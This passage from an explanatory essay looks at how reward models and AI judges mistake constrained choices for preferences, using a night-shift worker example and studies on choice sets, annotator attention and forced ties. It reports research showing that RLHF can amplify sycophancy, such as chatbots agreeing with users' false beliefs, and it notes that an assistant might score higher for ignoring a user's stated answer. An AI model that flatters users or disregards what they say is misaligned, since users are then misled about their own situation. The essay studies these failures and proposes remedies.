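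Vending machine sales are a real example. Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, used a year of data from 54 machines that reported their sales and stock every four hours. When a product sold out, its sales understated how many people wanted it, and some of those people bought something else, which made the remaining products look more popular than they were. Correcting for this raised the estimated effect of stock-outs on profit by 8% to 12%.

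The error can be much larger. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each brand would have if every buyer considered every brand. One brand's estimated share in one market rose from 17% to 50% when the researchers stopped assuming they knew which brands buyers had considered. In another market, the same brand's estimated share fell only from 22% to 20%.

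### Which mistakes about the options do harm?

The developer in the job example makes two mistakes. Each forced record includes a day job that was not available to the worker, and it omits unemployment, the worker's real alternative. Experiments by Freedman and colleagues suggest that making both mistakes can be far worse than making only the first.

After a simulated person demonstrated a route across one of the lava grids, the algorithm inferred the person's reward function twice, once using the true choice set and once using a wrong one. The loss is how much worse the algorithm's own route scored on the person's true reward when it used the wrong set. A negative loss means the wrong set happened to help.

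| What the algorithm got wrong | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left out options the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person lacked | Yes | -0.04 |
| Both | Yes | -0.001 |
| Added options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

Swapping the true set and the assumed set turns either of the first two errors into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either set. A worker who likes nights would have taken the night job with or without a day offer, so assuming that they turned down a day job does them little harm.

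The last two rows describe workers who wanted days. If the algorithm adds a day job to the choice set but keeps unemployment, it learns something false (nights are better than days) and something true (nights are better than no job). If it also drops unemployment, the worker's choice is the worst option in the assumed set, and the algorithm learns only the false preference. Bradley-Terry data takes this form whenever a developer records a forced night job as a win over a day job.

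The average loss of 2.06 comes from only 24 runs, and the worst had a loss of 24.7, so a few very bad runs account for much of the average.

### Labels from people who missed something

Annotators who compare two chatbot replies can at least see both options. They may still miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes each comparison with a formula:

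log-odds of picking the first reply = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better the first reply would seem to an annotator who had considered everything relevant. Attention measures how much of that difference affects the label. The default covers everything else that influences the annotator, such as the order or format of the replies. If attention is zero, the label reflects only the default.

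An even split between two replies can therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason most annotators missed. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A standard reward model learns a small score difference from both. A clause such as "it was the only offer" in the user's message could easily create the second case, since the best reply depends on those few words.

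In the earlier example of annotators who overlooked that clause, 60% picked reply A, which told the worker that nights suit them. That gave reply A a lead of 0.41, although annotators who noticed the constraint would have put it 0.85 behind. Xing's formula fits those labels with a true difference of -0.85, attention of 0.25 and a default of 0.62. It fits them equally well with a true difference of +0.41, full attention and no default, which would mean that reply A is better. Xing proves that for any values a researcher assumes for the replies, some set of defaults makes them match the labels exactly, so more labels or a larger reward model can't resolve the ambiguity.

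Less attentive annotators have to provide more labels to show which reply is better, even when there is no default and the researcher knows how attentive they are. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of attention, so annotators who are a tenth as attentive have to provide about a hundred times as many labels.

Uneven attention can also put replies in the wrong order even when most annotators pick the better reply in every pair. Suppose X, Y and Z are three replies in order from best to worst, and 60% of annotators pick X over Y, 60% pick X over Z, and 88% pick Y over Z. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.11 for Y, 0.99 for X and 0 for Z. Y comes first because annotators easily saw its advantage over Z but missed most of X's larger advantage over Z.

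In this example, no set of scores can match all three percentages. Xing looked for similar mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis used 15,001 votes, excluding ties and pairs of models with few votes. Mismatches accounted for 4.2% of the variation between pairs, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain this, but so could pooling votes from different people on different prompts. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

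A developer can't use this test to rule out overattribution. The job records would pass it because they compare only two options and a score difference of -0.32 matches them perfectly.

### When the annotator has to pick

An annotator who must choose one of two replies is making a constrained choice too. If both replies are bad, the label shows only which one the annotator found less bad. This doesn't harm a reward model, because it learns only score differences. But a developer who trained a chatbot to imitate the chosen replies would be treating a forced choice as approval.

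Equally good replies cause a different problem when people must choose between them, because something other than quality has to decide the label. Voters on Chatbot Arena can declare a tie, and they did in 31% of Xing's original sample. If the site had forced them to pick, the effect on the data would have depended on how they broke ties.

Suppose 69 of 100 annotators have a preference between two replies, and 60% of them prefer the shorter one, giving it a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. The other 31 see no difference but have to choose, and 70% of them pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough. The shorter reply now wins by only about 51 to 49, and its lead falls to 0.03. A reward model would learn that the two replies are almost equally good, although most annotators with a preference favoured the shorter one.

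Language models' answers also change when they don't have to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using pairs from a list of 16 values that included truthfulness and privacy. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers ranked each model's values from each set of answers, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. In some versions, a model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing.

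When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its value rankings from abstract questions and from dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose in the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas. Many of its forced answers to the abstract questions apparently reflected weak or arbitrary leanings that did not predict its choices in the dilemmas. A researcher who treated all of those answers as evidence of the model's values would have overattributed them to preference.

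Letting models decline in both settings had the opposite effect, and for many of them the correlation fell to around zero or below. These models may still have had values. The rankings excluded neutral answers, and some models gave almost nothing else, so their rankings were based on only a few choices. A model may also answer "Depends" because it was trained to avoid taking sides on moral questions, even if it would reliably act one way in practice.

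Mahajan and colleagues studied models' own choices, not how models label other people's preferences. But a judge that must name a winner for every pair will also label pairs it would otherwise call equal, and a reward model trained on the results can't distinguish these forced labels from the others.

### From the label to the assistant

Nobody appears to have traced the effects of an overattributed choice through a real training run. Researchers have measured how other errors affect parts of this process, so the steps below combine those measurements with predictions about constraints.

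Overattribution would first affect the labels. If annotators make independent mistakes in both directions, the mistakes largely cancel out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that when something pushes annotators' judgements in one direction for a long time, the bias remains in the average however many labels the developer collects. They offer this as a hypothesis about stressful working conditions, without measurements. The same reasoning applies to a shared habit of treating constrained choices as preferences, which the essay experiments suggest many annotators have.

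Using a language model judge instead of annotators may not help. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote replies to make them agree more effusively with the user. People preferred the effusive version about half the time, but three language model judges preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Judges with that tendency would probably favor Reply A. The judges in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

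A reward model can then turn a slight lean in its training labels into a strong one. In a sample of the training data for four reward models, annotators chose the reply with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two replies contained any. The trained models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that differed in jargon. Across five such features, including length and vagueness, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and -0.12 with people's. These correlations can't prove that the labels caused the models' preferences. Not every lean grows, since the reward models favored effusive agreement only about as much as people did.

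The last stage is training the chatbot against a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this changes what the chatbot writes. In the ideal version of the usual method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(k × score), where the score comes from the reward model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number k is larger when developers let the chatbot move further from its starting point.

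With reply A's lead of 0.41, a chatbot that initially writes replies A and B half the time each will write reply A 60% of the time when k is 1, nearly 90% when k is 5 and 98% when k is 10. Users could end up seeing almost nothing but reply A, even though only 60% of annotators picked it.

Developers can also skip this training, have the chatbot draft several replies, and send the one with the highest score. If each draft has a 50% chance of resembling reply A, and such drafts always score higher than the others, the highest-scoring of four drafts will resemble reply A 94% of the time.

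Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation makes an existing error more common when replies containing it are over-represented among those with high scores. The effect is small if the chatbot almost never wrote such replies before optimisation. In their experiments on chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. Applying this result to constraints is a prediction, and it depends on the reward model scoring reply A higher.

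### What the assistant remembers

Assistants that store facts about their users could make the error permanent. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *HabitusMem* that existing memory systems save repeatedly confirmed preferences and incidental observations in the same form, without recording the evidence for either. The night-shift worker's message could become the entry "prefers night work". The entry omits the constraint, so a model that reads it months later could not take the constraint into account, even if it would have handled the original message well.

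Instructions for writing profiles can reduce this risk but not remove it. A prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) tells a language model to ignore passing moods and one-off requests, and to store only what it can support with a direct quote from the user. It also lets the model store traits that it infers from what the user says. A model could quote "I took a night-shift job" as evidence that the user likes working nights, and leave out the clause saying that the user had no other offer.

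It is unclear how much damage this does. Lu and colleagues' system stores the evidence for each entry, when the entry applies and whether it is still current. When the system was trained without those details, two assistants' accuracy on a test of personalised answers fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points. But the test covered changing preferences and requests to forget things, and was not designed to measure errors about constrained choices.

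A wrong profile could also lead to choices that seem to confirm it. If an assistant believes that a user likes working nights, it may suggest mostly night jobs, and the user will then choose among those. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) examines what happens when the options people see depend on their tastes, and reports signs of this in hotel bookings. Many users saw hotels that already suited them and picked the cheapest, so a standard analysis exaggerated how much they cared about price.

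Their example with pets shows that even choices from a full menu can mislead. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only cats and dogs, and the others see fish as well. Only a quarter of the dog people see just cats and dogs, and the others also see fish.

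Overall, 62.5% of people would choose a dog from either menu. But half of those who see the short menu choose a dog, compared with 70% of those who see the long one. An analyst who didn't know that the two groups had different preferences might conclude that fish make dogs more attractive. The job example avoids this problem by assuming that day jobs are equally scarce for everyone, whatever they prefer. If people who dislike nights search harder for day jobs, leaving out the forced choices would not fully correct the estimate, because the remaining records would include too many of those people.

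### People with fewer options

Overattribution can occur only when a choice is constrained, so it should affect people more often when they have fewer options. Suppose two groups have identical tastes, with 70% of each preferring to work during the day, but 10% of the first group and 60% of the second can't get a daytime job.

| | More options | Fewer options |
|---|---|---|
| Can't get a day job | 10% | 60% |
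| Take a day job | 63% | 28% |
| Fitted difference (true value +0.85) | +0.53 | -0.94 |
| Prefer days but appear to prefer nights | 7% | 42% |

An evaluator that ignored the constraint would misjudge the preferences of six times as many people in the second group as in the first. It would also infer a difference in taste between the groups that does not exist. An assistant that personalised its advice on this basis might show day jobs to people who could already get them and night jobs to people who wanted to stop working nights.

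A lack of money can have the same effect even when every option stays on the list. Barseghyan and colleagues studied how households choose the deductible on their car insurance, the part of a repair bill that the household pays itself. A family with no savings may rule out a high deductible because it could not afford to pay that much after an accident. An observer who assumes the family considered every deductible would think it unusually cautious, when it may just be short of cash.

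Households that aren't poor can also have limited choice sets. In the insurance data, more than three in four households made choices that the researchers' model could explain only by assuming that the household hadn't considered every deductible. Some may have overlooked options they could easily afford. Wealthier people can therefore be misread too, although lack of money is less likely to limit their choices.

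Even an evaluator that identified every forced choice would estimate preferences less precisely for people with few options. With 100 job records from each group, it would have 90 free choices from people with more options and 40 from people with few. The margin of error on the fitted difference would be about 0.45 for the first group and 0.68 for the second.

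## What could reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for this bias in reward models, since nobody has yet measured it there. Researchers have tried several methods on related problems, in models and in people. Developers could apply these methods when collecting choices, having a judge interpret them, or training a reward model on them. Most of the methods can also overcorrect, leading an evaluator to give too little weight to choices that do reflect preference.

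### Recording more than the choice

The simplest step is to record what else was available. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give a formal reason to spend annotators' time on this kind of information. They show that a reward model's error on a pair of replies is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ |D(c) - M(c)| + |M(c) - M(g)|

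Here c is the user's true situation, g is the situation the model assumes, D is the true difference in value between the replies, and M is the model's estimate of that difference. Suppose reply A, which tells the night-shift worker that nights suit them, should score 0.85 below reply B. The model would score A 0.60 below B if it were told that the worker had only one offer. Instead it assumes a free choice and scores A 0.85 above B, an error of 1.70. Of this error, 0.25 comes from misjudging the replies and 1.45 from assuming the wrong situation. A record of the worker's offers could remove the 1.45.

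Pitis and colleagues did not try this with real annotators, so it remains a proposal. It also raises a privacy concern, because a list of the jobs someone was turned down for, or the flats they couldn't afford, is more sensitive than a list of the ones they took.

Developers can also let annotators answer "neither" or "equal". This would keep some of the arbitrary forced choices described earlier out of the data, but would also leave fewer usable comparisons. Experiments with people suggest that the option to decline does not by itself prevent overattribution. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, told 80 Belgian students about someone who had to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines, but did not show them the essay. The students rated the writer's attitude from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour), and could circle the midpoint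 if they couldn't tell.

Some students heard that the essay came from a study whose subject suited the topic, such as personality for euthanasia. When their answers were also anonymous, only 10% circled the midpoint, and the average ratings were 3.3 for euthanasia and 3.6 for the mines. When the study's subject did not suit the topic, 40% to 80% declined to judge. A prompt that introduces a language model judge as an expert on personality might likewise encourage it to guess, though this is untested.

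Other students expected to justify their ratings to a research director. At least half of them declined, whatever the study's subject. Accountability worked less well in a later experiment where students read the essay. It moved the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 on a 9-point scale, still on the "against" side, when the essay supposedly came from a linguistics seminar, but made no detectable difference when the essay supposedly came from a psychology seminar. Each group had only about ten students, and every essay took the "against" side. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, warn that accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse.

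Developers could hold annotators accountable for their ratings. A language model judge has no reputation to protect, so the nearest equivalent is to make it give reasons before its rating. Developers could also ask annotators and users why they made their choices. Their answers might reveal a constraint that nobody thought to record, but people sometimes invent good reasons for choices they had to make.

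Training annotators has better support. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), 243 people either watched a 30-minute video or played an hour-long detective game about three biases, including the fundamental attribution error. The game, which gave players feedback on their mistakes, reduced that error by 1.12 standard deviations immediately and 0.72 eight weeks later, compared with 0.38 and 0.52 for the video. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the test may explain part of the improvement. People might also have scored well by learning to blame the situation every time.

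Hooper, Erdogan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the essay experiment in *Perspective taking reduces the fundamental attribution error*. They trained some participants to take other people's perspectives, then showed everyone a video of an actor reading an essay on capital punishment. The training reduced the error. Putting people under the constraint themselves has worked less well. Writing an assigned speech did not reduce the error among Jones and Harris's American students, although a similar exercise did among Choi and Nisbett's Korean students. A developer could have a judge write an assigned essay before it rates one, but there is little reason to expect a model to learn what the Korean students apparently learned.

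### Putting the constraint in front of the judge

Making a constraint easier to use is a remedy that carries over more obviously to models. Scopelliti, Min and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, asked 306 Americans to rate two fund managers. One had lost money but beaten the market, and the other had made money but lagged behind it. People prone to correspondence bias rated the first manager 0.88 points lower than the second. This gap disappeared when a table showed each fund's return, the market's return and the difference between them. People less prone to the bias judged well with or without the table.

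A judge's prompt could present the night-shift case the same way, with the job the user took on one line and the jobs they could have had on the next. But the investment table also gave readers the result of the subtraction. To match that, the prompt would have to state how many people who dislike nights would accept their only offer, which developers will seldom know.

The judge could also write the list itself before it infers anything. In the closest test, Salemi and colleagues had small versions of three open models (Llama3, Mistral and Gemma) classify tweets about disasters. In one task, the models decided whether a tweet sought or offered help. They first wrote down the user's goal, which the researchers then added to the prompt as a hint. One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and gave a link. Llama3 read it as a request for help without the hint, but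 recognised it as an offer with the hint.

In the other task, the models sorted tweets by theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering, and the hint was a summary of the tweet, meant to supply context. The researchers scored both tasks from 0 to 100 with a measure that gives each category equal weight. On English tweets, the goal hint raised Llama3's and Mistral's scores by about 4 to 8 points, and the summary raised all three models' scores by 1 to 5. Telling a model to remove bias from its answer was less reliable, and lowered Mistral's score on one set of wildfire tweets from 77.6 to 74.0. In other languages, the hints scored higher than both alternatives in 8 of 12 comparisons. The method requires an extra model call for every message.

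These gains are in classification, and nobody in the tweets acted under a constraint that the models had to account for. The goal hint also corrected for too little attention to the person, not too much. A summary could even do harm, since a model summarizing the night-shift message might drop "it was the only offer" as a detail. It would be better to ask the model what else the user could have done.

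### Changing what the reward model learns

A reward model that receives the missing information may still not use it properly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons before scoring new replies. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, so that it described the opposite tastes. The models' predictions stayed the same in 85.95% of the cases they had originally got right. The models did use the history, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have used its content without taking into account which replies the user had picked. Simple changes to the prompt did not help.

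Wang and colleagues make a small temporary change to the model's weights for each past comparison, raising the reward for the chosen reply and lowering it for the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the effect. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods. But the method treats every recorded choice as a preference. If the history listed a night job as chosen over a day job that was never available to the user, a model that learned more faithfully from choices would also learn the false preference for night work more thoroughly.

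Training on pairs that differ only in the constraint would address the problem more directly. Pitis and colleagues built more than 20,000 examples on a similar principle. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The draft on nutrition is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the draft on sales is better if it is for a business competition. When given the scenario, a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 74.9% of the time before training on such examples and 96.2% afterward. On a separately built data set, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%.

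Even the trained model often failed to use context. When a prompt asked it to rate bad answers higher, it still gave the higher rating to the ordinarily preferred answer in 51.8% of a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training examples, and none of them concerned what a constrained choice reveals about preference.

For the night-shift case, a developer could write more messages and replies like those in the proposed reward-model test. The reply that attributes the job to a liking for nights should be labeled as better if the user turned down a day job, and the reply that attributes it to circumstances should be labeled as better if the user had no other offer. Ordinary preference data lacks this contrast. A model could still learn a crude rule from the new examples, such as penalizing any mention of enjoyment after the words "only offer". To counter this, the developer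 would also need a message in which the user had one offer and has come to love the work, with the reply about liking nights labeled as better.

If a choice reveals almost nothing about preference, the replies "nights suit you" and "days suit you" are equally unfounded, and the right label is a tie. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used tie labels for a different purpose. They paired two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answered it, and trained the reward model to score them equally. They also added pairs in which a language model had changed one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. Training on both kinds of pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. The edits changed the answers, not the user's circumstances, so tie labels for forced choices remain untested.

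The remaining option is to put the choice set into the formula. A forced choice then adds nothing to the training penalty, because -ln(1) = 0. The developer may not even need to know which choices were forced. In the earlier job example, 42% of people took day jobs. If a survey shows that a share a of job seekers could get one, and availability has nothing to do with taste, then

share taking day jobs = a × share preferring days

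If availability (a) is 60%, the share preferring days is 0.42/0.60, or 70%, which is correct. Setting a too low makes this estimate too high, and vice versa.

| Assumed share who can't get a day job | Inferred share preferring days | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | -0.32 |
| 20% | 52.5% | +0.10 |
| 40% (correct) | 70% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 84% | +1.66 |

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors only in small simulated worlds. Real choices are also harder to interpret because the options shown can change how attractive each one seems. *Pacos* (2023) builds such effects into a model of choice and predicts when people's preferences will reverse. Its tests used data from real users but did not include reward models for chatbots.

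### Discounting too much

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The developer overestimates how many people had no alternative, and so concludes that day work is far more popular than it is. Some people wanted the night jobs they took, but the correction attributes their choice to a lack of alternatives.

A judge can wrongly discount an individual's real preference. Corneille and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which readers who suspected that a writer had taken a position to please someone did not infer that the writer believed it, even when the essay was convincing. A judge prompted to look for hidden pressure might be that suspicious of everyone, including a user who turned down a day job and says they enjoy the quiet. A test that includes only assigned essays would miss this error, which is another reason to keep the condition in which writers choose their position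 freely.

An evaluator that accepts every claim of constraint would also be easy to fool. Suppose 100 employees sent customers a misleading email. Fifty had orders to send it and say so. The other 50 sent it willingly, and 20 of them falsely claim to have had orders. The evaluator would be wrong about 20 of the 70 people who claim to have had orders. Rejecting every claim would be worse, because it would misjudge the 50 who are telling the truth. A stated constraint is evidence that the constraint existed, but that evidence is weaker the more often people make such claims falsely.

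### When the constraint shapes the preference

A constraint can change what people want as well as hide it. People may unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that satisfying wants adjusted in this way is a poor measure of whether a society treats people well. Martha Nussbaum developed the point in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India where only men could move up to better-paid work, and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum denies that such acceptance settles what Jayamma is owed.

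Critics find this condescending. Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that women in restrictive communities often know exactly what they are accepting, and choose a bundle in which they put up with the parts they dislike for the sake of the parts they value. Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection, that outsiders may too readily dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation.

Much of this dispute concerns justice, which an evaluator can leave unsettled when it scores advice about sleep and meals, but it does have to estimate what the user wants. If the night-shift worker says after two years that they have grown to like nights, that is good evidence that they like nights now, even if they changed their mind because they had no alternative. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse a day job, because a preference that adapted to a lack of options may shift again when the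 options change. Narayan's point also applies, since the worker may like the night bonus and the free afternoons but not the hours.

An assistant can therefore plan around the night shifts and still mention a day-shift opening if one comes up. It has no good reason to tell the worker that they only think they like nights. An evaluator that rewarded it for saying that would replace the original bias with overconfidence that the worker's preference isn't real.

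### Asking the user

Reply B avoids both errors by asking whether the user would like to move to day shifts. Suppose a long-term plan is worth 10 points to the user if it matches their real preference and nothing if it doesn't, and that answering a question loses them 1 point. If the forced choice leaves a 53% chance that they like nights, planning for nights is worth 5.3 points on average, planning for days is worth 4.7, and asking first is worth 9. With these numbers, guessing is better only when the assistant is more than 90% sure, as it might be if the user had just said that they love the work.

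The calculation assumes that the user answers honestly and that the assistant acts on the answer. Training may not encourage the assistant to do this, or even to ask. Annotators who compare single replies see the drawback of a question at once, but never see the better plan it leads to. A reward model may also fail to favour a reply that fits the user's answer. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer responses in the style that a prompt calls for, and three models from the Skywork family averaged only 65% to 70%. If reward models do no better with stated preferences about working hours, an assistant could score higher for ignoring the user's answer than for following it.
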